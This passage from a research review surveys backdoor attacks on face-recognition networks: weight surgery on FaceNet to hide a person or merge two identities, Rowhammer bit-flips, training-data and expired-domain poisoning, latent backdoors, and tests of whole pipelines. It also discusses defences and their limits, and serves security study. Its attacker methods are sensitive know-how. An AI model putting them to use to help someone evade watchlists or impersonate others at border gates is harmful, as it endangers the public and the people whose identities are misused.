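To make the network confuse two people, the attacker removes the component of each embedding that lies along the difference between the two people's central directions. For example, FaceNet places strangers roughly at right angles, so one person might be at (1, 0, 0) and the other at (0, 1, 0). The difference is (1, −1, 0). Removing the component along it moves both people to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 1. A third person at (0, 0, 1) is unaffected.

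Merging has a drawback that hiding does not. It shortens the two central directions from length 1 to about 0.71, while the variation between photos stays about as large, so the merged cone is wider relative to its length than either original. Zehavi and colleagues calculated that the squared distance between two photos in it can roughly double, which pushes some pairs over the threshold for a match. They partly made up for this by stretching the space along the shared direction. More stretching produces more false matches between the two people, but also distorts the space more for everyone else.

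The two backdoors suit different attacks. The one that hides a person lets him walk past a camera that compares faces with a watchlist, or prevents a system from linking sightings of him on different streets. It would work against him at a passport gate, because the gate requires a match and a failure would presumably bring an officer. There he would need the merging backdoor, which lets him travel on the passport of an accomplice who looks nothing like him. Merging can also make a street-camera system attribute the accomplice's movements to him.

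### Results on the two FaceNet files

The targets came from Pins Face Recognition, a public collection of celebrity photos. For each combination of weights and test set, Zehavi and colleagues ran 100 attacks on randomly chosen people, using nine tenths of a person's photos to calculate the change and the remaining tenth to measure success. They measured clean accuracy on LFW and on SLLFW, a harder version of LFW in which the pairs of different people look alike.

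| Weights | Test set | Clean accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy after hiding | Hidden person's pairs rejected | Accuracy after merging | Merged people's pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

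Hiding a person worked in 97.41% to 99.53% of pairs, and merging two people worked in 67.52% to 94.82%. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 0.19 percentage points, or about 11 of the 6,000 pairs in the test. On LFW, the test that most users would run, the loss never exceeded 0.05 points, and the score rose slightly with the CASIA-WebFace weights.

Differences in set-up again affected accuracy more than the tampering did. The unaltered VGGFace2 model scored 99.35% on LFW, 0.30 points below Sandberg's own figure, and that gap is six times the largest loss either backdoor caused.

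Merging did worse on SLLFW because of the threshold. For each test, the team picked the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the rest of that benchmark. The embeddings of look-alikes are closer together than those of random strangers, so the best threshold for SLLFW is stricter, and more photos in the widened merged cone are too far apart to match. The stricter threshold also makes it easier to hide people, so the success rate for hiding rose. The altered weights and the method were the same in both cases, so an operator's choice of threshold can strongly affect whether a merging backdoor works.

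Deployed systems may use stricter thresholds than either of these. A threshold chosen for the best accuracy on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs allows too many false matches for a border gate or a large watchlist. At a false match rate of one in a million, merging would probably succeed less often than in the table and hiding more often, but Zehavi and colleagues did not measure this.

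The researchers tested whether some people resist the attack. They expected celebrities with many photos to be the easiest for the network to recognise, and therefore the hardest to hide. For the ten people with the most photos in the collection, the altered VGGFace2 model rejected between 97.02% and 98.31% of matching pairs. The researchers also merged people who look nothing alike. Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched each other in 98.47% of pairs, and three other mismatched couples did about as well. The average for random pairs was lower, at 94.82%, so looking very different offered no protection.

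The published success rates may partly reflect the fame of the people tested. VGGFace2 contains many actors and politicians, and a network should produce unusually tight cones for people it was trained on. Zehavi and colleagues removed people who appear in LFW from the experiments with random targets, but do not mention removing people who appear in the training collections. Someone who wants to hide will often be a private person who is absent from the training data and has far fewer photos to work from. The geometry gives no reason to expect the attack to fail for such a person, but the published success rates don't directly measure that case.

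In another experiment, they hid all ten celebrities in one model, applying each change to the file produced by the last. Every success rate stayed within 1.01 points of its earlier value, and the lowest was 96.39%. Clean accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. Four merged couples also coexisted in a single model, with a loss of 0.37 points. A backdoor learned in training tends to fade when the model is later trained on different data, but these changes to the weights barely affect one another. Several attackers unaware of each other could therefore alter successive copies of the same file, and anyone who downloaded the last copy would get all of the backdoors.

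Zehavi and colleagues put the average success of Dumford and Scheirer's earlier random search at about 37%, against 94.82% for their own merging attack in the most similar setting. This comparison is rough because the networks and tests differ. It may even favour the random search, because Dumford and Scheirer published averages only for networks that had passed the 15% mark.

### Hiding needs every comparison to fail

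The success rates apply to single pairs of photos, so a person's chance of escaping recognition falls as more pairs are compared. Suppose a watchlist holds ten photos of a hidden man, and each comparison independently fails to match him 97.41% of the time. A single snapshot of him then has a 0.9741¹⁰, or about 77%, chance of escaping all ten comparisons. After ten snapshots, or 100 comparisons, his chance of remaining unrecognised is about 7%.

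Real comparisons aren't independent, especially when they share a photo, and a stricter threshold would help the hidden person. Even so, more comparisons make him more likely to be recognized, because he has to avoid a match in every one, and a camera that records him for several seconds allows many. A merged impostor needs only one match and can often try again, so a merging rate of 67.52% could be more useful in practice than a hiding rate of 97%.

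The researchers ran all of these experiments in a laboratory, on still photos they had already cropped, and they knew the weights and network design exactly. An attacker can easily get the same information when the model is a public file. A bigger uncertainty is whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. Many users fine-tune the last layer, which contains the backdoor, on their own photos, and this might restore the missing direction. Zehavi and colleagues did not test this. Neither they nor Dumford and Scheirer attacked a deployed system.

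FaceNet may also be a comparatively easy target. In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) examined several leading pretrained face models and found that their embeddings lie close to a space with fewer dimensions than each embedding has numbers, which makes weight surgery less effective. A likely reason is that fewer usable dimensions leave less room for different people's directions to be at right angles, so removing one person's direction removes more of other people's. The protection is accidental, and Bowditch and colleagues, who call it a weak defence in their title, also proposed a way for an attacker to overcome it.

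### Why the altered file looks fine-tuned

Removing a direction is a linear operation, which means it only adds up multiples of the existing numbers. The last layer of a face-embedding model is usually linear too, so the attacker can make the change by editing that layer's existing weights. The altered file has the same layers, number of weights and size as the original. A user who compares the two files will find differences only in the last layer.

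Legitimate fine-tuning usually looks the same, so the comparison seems to confirm the uploader's account. Zehavi and colleagues suggest that a user may also assume such a small edit can't contain anything elaborate.

Hashes give limited protection against tampering. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on detecting weight surgery, point out that a fine-tuned model has no earlier hash to match. Its uploader can publish a correct hash for the tampered file. An attacker inside an organisation could also make the change during a routine model update, when everyone expects the hash to change. Even when a mismatch reveals an edit, it does not show whose faces the edit affects.

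Many backdoor detectors look for a trigger, a small pattern that produces the attacker's chosen result on any picture. They try to reconstruct the pattern or filter out inputs that seem to contain it. Weight surgery uses no such pattern, because the backdoor responds to ordinary photos of a particular face. Zehavi and colleagues therefore concluded that existing defences would probably fail. Their argument is persuasive, but they did not report running those detectors on their altered models.

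Altering a model to hide a person or merge a pair of people leaves a trace in the last layer's weights. These weights form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, whose rank is the number of independent directions in which the layer's output can vary. For a FaceNet model with 512 outputs, the rank should be 512, because the random noise in training makes it very unlikely that any direction is missing entirely. Hiding one person or merging one pair removes a direction and lowers the rank to 511, and hiding ten people would lower it to 502.

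The rank check requires no photos or clean copy of the model, and a standard mathematics library can do it in moments. A missing direction in a supposedly fine-tuned face model would be a strong reason to distrust it, unless the maker had deliberately compressed that layer. But Zehavi and colleagues also built a version of the attack that passes the check, so full rank is not evidence that a file is clean.

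### Changing weights in a computer's memory

An attacker can also leave the weights file alone and alter the copy loaded into the computer's memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge, in tightly packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows repeatedly to disturb the charge in neighbouring rows, which can flip bits that the program has no permission to change. Since 2025, several teams have used Rowhammer to plant backdoors in image classifiers that were already running.

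Flipping a single bit in one weight can be enough to plant a backdoor. Computers store a full-precision weight as a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and flipping one bit of the exponent can turn 0.75 into 1.5. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) chose a weight in a classifier's final layer that connects one internal feature to one possible answer. They then computed a trigger pattern that strongly activates that feature. The larger weight makes almost no difference on ordinary pictures, but it makes the classifier give the chosen answer when a picture contains the trigger.

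OneFlip, an attack that flips a single bit in a model's weights, succeeded on average for 99.6% of the pictures with the trigger and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 0.06%. The attacker must know the model's weights and be able to run a program on the same machine. If the weights are open, anyone can meet the first condition by downloading them. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents another single-flip attack, designed for quantized models, which store their weights as small whole numbers to save space.

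OneFlip's results look less dependable on other hardware. Hammering a memory row usually flips some neighbouring bits as well, and the vulnerable bits differ from chip to chip. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran OneFlip on three memory modules from different manufacturers. With one classifier, its success rate on the worst module was 66.7%, and clean accuracy fell from about 90% to 64.2%. With a larger classifier, accuracy dropped as low as 52.5%. Users would soon notice that such a model was broken. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip, because it comes from a rival team that used the same trigger size and position for every method.

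The same team's method, ROBBIN, first maps which bits a particular chip will flip, then designs the backdoor around all of them. It reached a success rate close to 90% on all three modules and kept clean accuracy above 83%. Part of that success came from the trigger patch alone, which on one classifier fooled the unaltered network in 49% of cases at full precision and 62% when quantized. The flips raised these figures to 90% and 95% but lowered clean accuracy by about five points, a far more visible loss than weight surgery causes.

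In *BridgeHammer* (November 2026), Wang, Roy and Fei extended the attack to computers whose main processor and built-in graphics processor share memory. A program on the main processor corrupted weights that the graphics processor then used. Over six combinations of network and number format, the average success rate was 88.9% and the average clean accuracy was 86.3%. The attacking program had to follow the victim program's progress and pause it twice at the right moments. The researchers ran the classifiers with Intel's OpenVINO, which also offers a converted copy of Sandberg's CASIA-WebFace model, but they did not attack that model.

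These changes are never saved to disk. Reloading the model restores the clean weights, so, as Roy and colleagues note, an inspector who tests a fresh copy will find nothing wrong. For the same reason, a matching file hash does not verify the weights a running system is using.

None of these three teams tested a face model. Li and colleagues used datasets of everyday pictures and traffic signs, and Roy and colleagues used everyday pictures. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) had already listed face recognition as future work for bit-flip attacks. SecurityWeek's report on OneFlip gave a hypothetical example, not based on any experiment, of a face recogniser that mistakes anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for the company's chief executive. George Mason University, where OneFlip was developed, said in 2025 that the work had so far been limited to image classifiers.

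OneFlip would be hard to apply to face recognition because it depends on a final layer with one output for each possible answer, and a face-embedding model in normal use works without one. Performing weight surgery by flipping bits in memory would be harder still, because it changes nearly every number in the last layer, which in FaceNet has more than 360,000 weights. By comparison, ROBBIN flipped between 70 and 434 bits in the quantized classifiers that Roy and colleagues compared across the three modules. An attacker would need a new design that makes two embeddings match, or fail to match, with only the few flips that a particular memory chip allows.

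## Experiments that plant backdoors during training

An attacker who can influence a model's training can add misleading examples to the training photos. The ordinary training procedure then finds weights that fit these examples along with the rest, so the attacker does not have to work out which weights to change. This is called data poisoning, and researchers have used it to plant backdoors in neural networks since 2017. Most of them worked with closed-set models, though, and their results apply only partly to a face-embedding model such as FaceNet.

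### How a model learns a backdoor

A typical poisoned example is a photo with two changes. The attacker adds the trigger, say a pair of purple sunglasses, and replaces the name of the person in the photo with the name of a target, the person he wants the system to see. Training then reduces a loss with two parts:

L = Σ loss(clean photo, true name) + Σ loss(poisoned photo, target's name)

The faces in the second sum belong to many people and have little in common except the sunglasses, so the easiest way to reduce that sum is to associate the sunglasses with the target. This barely increases the first sum, because few people in it wear sunglasses, so clean accuracy stays high.

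The attacker can also add the trigger faintly, by blending it into the photo:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

Here x is a pixel's brightness in the original photo, p is the trigger picture's brightness at the same place, and m is the trigger's strength, from 0 to 1. If x is 200, p is 50 and m is 0.2, the new brightness is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170, a change that is easy to overlook. The strength can vary across the picture. If m is 1 on the sunglasses and 0 everywhere else, the formula pastes solid sunglasses onto the face.

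A one-to-one backdoor makes the model misidentify one particular person as another, so that only Alice is recognized as Bob when she wears the trigger sunglasses. An all-to-one backdoor makes the model identify anyone wearing them as Bob. An attacker can lend an all-to-one trigger to accomplices, but an innocent person in similar sunglasses might also activate the backdoor.

The wrong names are a weakness of the method, because anyone who looks through Bob's training photos will find strangers among them. *Wicked Oddities* studies an attacker who avoids this by supplying only photos of the target, all correctly named. The trigger then appears on some genuine photos of Bob, and the network may learn to treat it as one of his features.

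### Digits, road signs and early face recognisers

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a user who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts the result if it scores well on the user's own test data. Their first network read handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.5%. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They tried all 90 one-to-one backdoors, such as making a 1 read as a 5, and in every case the network gave the planned wrong answer for at least 99.9% of the digits with the pixel. The error rate on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. A training set with 10% poisoned images was enough to plant the backdoor.

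Gu and colleagues poisoned a road-sign recogniser trained on 8,612 images of American signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and the altered network misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on signs without stickers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker used in training, against 90.0% for an unaltered network. They also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

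In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied face recognition and assumed a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know the network or the rest of the training photos and can only add a few pictures to the training set, as a dishonest employee might. Their main test network was DeepID, which they trained as a closed-set classifier on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people.

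Their smallest attack used five poisoned images. They took a photo of one person, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled the copies as somebody else. In all ten trials, the trained network gave the wrong name to every test image, and its accuracy on clean images barely changed. But the test images were noisy copies of the same photo, and a door camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. The result is therefore better evidence that networks memorise pictures than that the attack would get the person past a door camera.

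An all-to-one backdoor needed more poisoned images. With 57 images onto which Chen and colleagues had digitally pasted medium-sized glasses, the attack success rate was around 90%. Those images were about 0.01% of the collection, but the average person in it had fewer than 470 photos, so the poisoned images would make up at least a tenth of the photos under a typical target's name. Somebody who checked that name would have a good chance of noticing them.

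Blending makes the images harder to notice, but it works better with some triggers than others. At m = 0.2, 57 images with purple sunglasses still gave a success rate above 90%. With large black-framed glasses, which cover less of the face, the rate was 7.25%, and the attack needed about ten times as many images to do as well.

Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends in real glasses from five angles. For each friend, they trained the model on photos of the other four and some digitally edited photos, then tested the backdoor on that friend. With 40 poisoned images, two of the five could impersonate the target every time in the real sunglasses. The other three did not succeed every time even with 200. Other glasses never triggered the backdoor, which makes accidental discovery less likely.

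*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), by Liu, Ma and colleagues, reduced the need for training data in another way. According to *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), by Yao, Li and colleagues, the attacker computes the trigger from the network itself, choosing a pattern that already produces a strong response in some of its neurons. Less training is then needed to connect that response to the target. The attacker needs a copy of the network, which is easy to get when the weights are public.

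### Real objects as triggers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) reported the most thorough test with physical triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven ordinary objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They then fine-tuned the last two layers of three face networks that others had trained on VGG Face, an Oxford dataset older than VGGFace2. They poisoned a quarter of the fine-tuning photos.

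| Trigger | Success, VGG16 | Success, DenseNet | Success, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

A clean network choosing among ten people picks the target about 10% of the time, so even the earrings had a large effect. They also harmed ordinary recognition the most, with clean accuracy on DenseNet falling to 63%. The position of the trigger explains most of the difference in success rates. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off the face, it fell to 81%. Face networks rely mainly on the middle of the face and make little use of what is beside it.

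The backdoors still worked on blurred and heavily compressed photos. Real sunglasses and bandanas also activated backdoors that the researchers had trained with digitally pasted ones, so an attacker doesn't need photos of people wearing the object.

The amount of poisoned data required seems less realistic. Wenger and colleagues found that 15% to 25% of the training photos had to be poisoned. With their set of about 430 clean photos, 25% means adding more than 140 poisoned ones, all labeled as a target who has only about 43 genuine photos. In a more plausible test, they mixed the ten volunteers with 65 public figures and poisoned only a quarter of the volunteers' photos. Sunglasses still worked as a trigger every time, while the success rate for white tape fell to 68%.

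Later closed-set experiments use much the same method. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) used 500 poisoned images in a dataset of 1,595 people, with the trigger blended in at 0.2 to 0.4. Some newer triggers are subtler, such as the light make-up on the attacker's face described in *From Detection to Correction* (2025).

### Backdoors for people outside the training data

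In all these face experiments, the target is one of the names that the network can output. A FaceNet user discards those names, so a backdoor that turns anyone in sunglasses into "person 512" is useless unless the operator happens to enrol person 512. In an open-set system, the attack must also bring the embedding of the disguised face within the match threshold of the target's embedding. This is a stricter condition than in a closed-set system, where the target only needs to score higher than the other names on the list (some systems also require a minimum confidence).

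The backdoor may still partly carry over, because Sandberg's FaceNet networks were trained as classifiers, and poisoned photos in that training would push the embeddings of people in sunglasses towards the target's. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) tested how well such backdoors carry over and found that closed-set attacks perform poorly on open-set tasks.

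In one test on LFW, the researchers used a hat as the trigger and set the threshold to allow one false match in a thousand. A FaceNet model they had trained with poisoned photos of 100 people linked the hat to the target in only 28.4% of attempts. It also missed 44.6% of genuine pairs, too many for practical use. With ArcFace, the attack worked in 73.6% of attempts, but the model missed 41.0% of genuine pairs.

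The small training sets may explain much of this damage. The FaceNet model that Voth and colleagues trained on only five people missed 92.7% of genuine pairs, roughly twice as many as the one they trained on 100. Sandberg's training set had 8,631 people. An attacker who trained on all of VGGFace2 might therefore produce a poisoned model that recognises ordinary faces well, and the test doesn't rule out that its backdoor would work too.

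Voth and colleagues then designed a loss function for open-set backdoors called Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. One part preserves the model's normal behaviour on faces without the trigger, and the other teaches it the attacker's behaviour on faces with the trigger. The attacker has to run the training, as somebody who uploads a "fine-tuned FaceNet" can, because an honest trainer would not choose this loss.

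*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an earlier open-set attack that needs no trigger and no chosen victim. The backdoored system accepts the attacker's own face as a match for anybody, including people who enrol after the attack. Guo, Tondi and Barni started from Sandberg's FaceNet weights and trained on VGGFace2, after removing the people who also appear in their test collections.

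Guo and colleagues' system runs two photos through identical copies of the network and takes the difference between each pair of corresponding features. It uses 1,792 features from an earlier layer than the usual embedding. Instead of measuring the distance between embeddings, it passes these differences to two additional layers that learn to answer "same" or "different". To poison the training, Guo and colleagues replaced one photo in some of the pairs with a photo of the attacker and labelled the pair "same". Each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn, with ten photos for training and three others for testing.

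| Share of poisoned pairs | Enrolled people impersonated with one photo | With three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55–1.78% | 1.52–2.68% |
| 1% | 56.14–79.3% | 83.8–86.23% |
| 2% | 81.79–97.33% | 94.73–98.69% |
| 3% | 85.11–98.23% | 98.93–99.14% |

These results are for LFW, where accuracy on ordinary pairs was 94.51% for the clean system and between 93.14% and 94.36% for the poisoned ones. Even the clean figure is weak, since Sandberg's weights reach 99.65% with a plain comparison of embeddings, and a user who knew that might reject the whole design. Training used more than 20 million pairs, so the 1% poisoning rate required over 200,000 poisoned pairs, which only somebody who controls the training can arrange.

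Guo and colleagues froze the FaceNet part of the system, so the backdoor lies entirely in the two added layers. An operator who downloads a FaceNet checkpoint and compares embeddings by distance would not inherit it.

The geometry of embeddings also makes it hard to build a master key into the checkpoint itself. If the enrolled people's embeddings are at right angles to one another, the squared cosines between the attacker's embedding and theirs add up to at most 1. At a squared-distance threshold of 1.1, a match needs a cosine of at least 0.45, whose square is about 0.2, so the attacker can match at most four people. Real strangers' embeddings are only roughly at right angles, which loosens the limit, but one point on the sphere still cannot be close to everyone. The master key is therefore mainly a danger for buyers of a complete verification system with its own learned comparison.

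### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

In the BadNets experiments, retraining a poisoned network on clean data removed most of the backdoor's effect but not all of it. Many users assume that such retraining will remove anything hidden in a downloaded model. One of the poisoned American road-sign networks classified only 1.3% of signs correctly when they carried a yellow square. Gu and colleagues then retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish signs, and the new network was right 61.6% of the time with the square and 74.9% without it. A network that had never been poisoned also lost a little accuracy to the square, falling from 72.7% to 70.2%.

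The remainder came from neurons in the earlier layers, which retraining had not changed and which still responded to the square. An attacker can strengthen this effect before handing over the network. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20, the Swedish network's accuracy fell to 45.1% on images with the square and 68.3% on clean images.

Yao and colleagues designed a backdoor specifically to survive fine-tuning. Their "latent" backdoor targets someone the released model can't yet identify, such as an employee of a company that may later adapt it. The attacker collects photos of this person, retrains the model on these and on photos of other people, and computes a trigger. He then adjusts the weights so that, in one of the earlier layers, any face with the trigger produces nearly the same features as the target's face. Finally, he removes the target's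 name from the model's outputs.

The released model has no output for the target, so testing its outputs doesn't reveal the backdoor. When the company adds its employees' names and fine-tunes the last layers on clean data, those layers learn to associate certain features with the target. The trigger already produces those features, so the fine-tuning completes the backdoor.

Yao and colleagues tried the attack on politicians' faces, irises and traffic signs. It works only if the victim doesn't retrain the layers that carry the backdoor, which the attacker can encourage in the model's instructions. Tutorials from Google and Facebook already recommended retraining only the last layer. Of four defences Yao and colleagues tested, only retraining several layers disrupted the backdoor, and this may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

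These experiments used classifiers, but the idea suits embedding models rather well. If the attacker makes the trigger reproduce the target's embedding, an operator should activate the backdoor just by enrolling the target, without any fine-tuning. The attacker still has to know in advance whom to impersonate.

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that does nothing until the user customises the model through visual prompt learning. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border, and adds it to every picture so that the model performs a new task. The backdoor activates only when a picture contains both the learned pattern and the attacker's trigger.

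The attacker cannot know which border the user will use, so he learns one himself on similar pictures and adjusts the weights so that the trigger works with it. He then learns a new border for the adjusted model and repeats the process. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday pictures, the attack worked 98.66% of the time with a ResNet50 network.

In one test, the trigger worked in 0.10% of cases before customisation, the same as in a clean model, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. A user who tests the download thoroughly, but only before customising it, can therefore miss the backdoor. The attack requires the user to choose prompt learning and follow the provider's scheme for translating old labels into new ones, and the attacker needs a fair idea of the new task. If the attacker's practice pictures are too different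 from those in the new task, the customised model can turn out nearly useless, which the user would notice.

Yang and colleagues used prompt learning on general image models, which is not the usual way to adapt a FaceNet model. Their result is a reason to retest a model after customising it, but it is not evidence about fine-tuning, which changes the weights. For fine-tuning, the evidence is that a well-placed backdoor still works after only the last layers are retrained, and that retraining more of the network gives better protection. None of these experiments fine-tuned a poisoned FaceNet checkpoint.

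### Poisoning a public photo collection

Most poisoning experiments begin with the poisoned photos already in the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined how an outsider could put them there. Some datasets contain only web addresses, each with a name or caption, so each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domain names later expire, and anyone can then buy them and serve different pictures from the old addresses.

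In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked the domains in ten image collections. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two very large general collections, for $60 a year. Three of the ten were face collections, which were older and had a larger share of dead addresses.

| Collection | Photos listed | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Hashes of the photos |
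|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | Published, but download tools mostly ignore them |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | Added later, but download tools mostly ignore them |

In VGG Face, 0.17% is about 4,400 photos, far more than the 57 that Chen and colleagues needed. But this comparison makes the attack look easier than it is. The attacker can't change the names in the list, so for an all-to-one backdoor he has to find enough dead addresses under the target's name, and the ones he can afford may be scattered over many people. If he does find enough, he can use them to serve pictures of strangers in sunglasses, which the list will label with the target's name.

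Buying a collection's expired domains affects only people who download the collection afterwards. To find out whether anyone still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each collection and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted at least three full downloads a month of VGG Face and at least seven of FaceScrub. They also looked for signs of an earlier attack of this kind on two general collections and found none. They did not report a similar search of the face collections.

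Neither VGGFace2 nor CASIA-WebFace was among the ten datasets. VGGFace2 circulates as an archive of the photos themselves, so buying an expired domain doesn't change what people download. Nor can buying one now affect the weights that Sandberg trained in 2018. Anyone who trains a new FaceNet from the torrent copy has to trust whoever packed the archive, who could have altered any photo in it at no cost.

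## Tests of backdoors in complete face-recognition systems

Most of the experiments described so far fed already cropped photos to a single network. In a working system, other software first finds the face, straightens it and often checks that a live person is in front of the camera. Any of these steps could remove or distort a trigger. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, tested whether a backdoor in one model still works after a photo has passed through every stage. They believe theirs is the first such study.

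### The system and the insider

Their system starts with a detector, a network that draws a box around each face and marks five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Ordinary code then uses the landmarks to crop and rotate the face to put its features in standard positions, a step called alignment. A liveness check, also called an antispoofing model, rejects printed photos and screens. The embedding model and the matcher then recognize the face.

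The team could build 20 configurations from two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding models. None of the embedding models is FaceNet. The researchers trained all five as classifiers over thousands of people, much as Sandberg trained his networks, but with large-margin losses such as ArcFace's. These losses lower the correct person's score during training, so the network has to pack each person's embeddings more tightly to classify them correctly.

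In 14 of the 15 attack scenarios, the attacker tampers with one model, either by poisoning its training data or by supplying the finished network. The other scenario leaves every model intact and relies on a pattern worn at enrolment, as in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024). The scenarios differ in the model, the trigger and the planted behaviour. Some triggers are patches that cover at most a tenth of the face, and another is a wave pattern blended over the whole face.

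The operator of an open-set system probably never enrols anyone from the training data. Le Roux and colleagues' attacker therefore uses an insider, perhaps a dishonest employee, who enrols while wearing the trigger. The stored embedding then reflects the trigger more than the insider's face, so anyone who wears the trigger later can match it.

The attack needs an insider, which limits it considerably. Outsiders get the insider's access, not that of a victim they choose, and the insider has to enrol with something odd on or near the face. A clerk at an enrolment desk would probably object to this, but an app that lets people enrol at home might accept it. The team did not test attacks that hide somebody from a camera.

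### Each model on its own

A companion paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (2025), also describes the two detector attacks. The first makes the detector report a face wherever the trigger appears. The researchers planted it by pasting the trigger into training photos and labeling it as a face, with a box around it and five evenly spaced landmarks inside the box. The second puts the trigger on real faces and rotates their annotated landmarks by 30 degrees, so that the alignment code misaligns the face. Average success rates were 99.3% for fake faces and 99.6% for rotated landmarks, and the detectors still found ordinary faces as well as before.

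Tampered liveness checks accepted 100% of spoofs that carried the trigger, for all four triggers tested. Only the wave trigger noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy, from 92.8% to 80.1%.

Embedding models also reached 100% with every trigger the team tried when the poisoned photos carried the wrong person's name. For these tests, the team trained a clean network further on poisoned data, as someone who uploads a "fine-tuned" copy of a public model could do. The LFW accuracy of one network, MobileFaceNet, was 99.6% before the tampering and 99.5% after. When the poisoned photos were genuine photos of the target with correct names, the result depended on the trigger. On MobileFaceNet, a patch that the team calls a mask still reached 100%, but a small patch produced a match in at most 3.5% of test pairs.

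Le Roux and colleagues needed only poisoned data, while Voth and colleagues also designed a special loss function. Scale probably explains part of the difference, since Voth and colleagues trained their poisoned FaceNet on photos of at most 100 people. The newer test may also be easier to pass, because both photos carry the trigger and only have to match each other.

Master-face backdoors, which should let one person match everybody without an insider, mostly failed. The best average success rate was 15.2% with the wave trigger and 9.4% with a patch, and the weakest embedding model was the easiest to fool. These low rates fit the geometric limit on master keys. Guo and colleagues' system avoided that limit by learning its own way to compare faces.

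One failed master-face model also showed that testing a model on its own can miss a serious fault. Its LFW accuracy was 98.9%, the same as the clean model's, but in the complete system it matched almost every pair of strangers. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that grey padding from the alignment step activated the backdoor on every face. Testing on IJB-B, a harder benchmark, would have revealed the problem. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, the model missed 99.1% of true pairs, compared with 16.7% for the clean model.

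### From 100% to 20%

To score a whole system, Le Roux and colleagues multiply three numbers into a survival rate:

survival rate = D × L × M

D is the detector's average precision on faces with the trigger, which is roughly the share it finds. L is the share of those faces that the liveness check accepts as live. M is the share of pairs of different people, both wearing the trigger, that the matcher then accepts as a match.

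One configuration combines a small detector, MobileNetV1, with the liveness check AENet and a poisoned MobileFaceNet. With the wave as trigger, the survival rate is 0.942 × 0.794 × 0.953, or about 71%. With a small patch, it is 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or about 20%. The patch does better than the wave at the first and last stages but usually fails the liveness check.

AENet, which detects paper and screens, accepts 96.0% of live faces without a trigger but only 20.5% of the same faces with the patch. A flat patch with sharp edges presumably looks like a piece of a printed photo. The wave changes every pixel slightly and leaves no edge to detect, but it is much harder to wear. Some systems also include a separate check of photo quality, which would not stop many patches. The check the team tried accepted 90.3% of faces with the small patch.

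The formula includes the first two stages only once, although a match involves two photos, so it describes an attacker who arrives after the insider has enrolled successfully. An insider with the patch would also face the 20% odds, but may be able to keep trying.

Alignment can also ruin a trigger. Tested alone, a tampered AENet accepted every spoof with a patch, but in the complete system it accepted only 43.3% of them. A trigger computed to excite particular neurons did worst, with the check accepting 7.0% of spoofs with it and 7.9% without it, so the backdoor no longer worked. Le Roux and colleagues suppose that cropping and rotating the face destroyed the trigger's fine detail.

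### How much of this is the backdoor?

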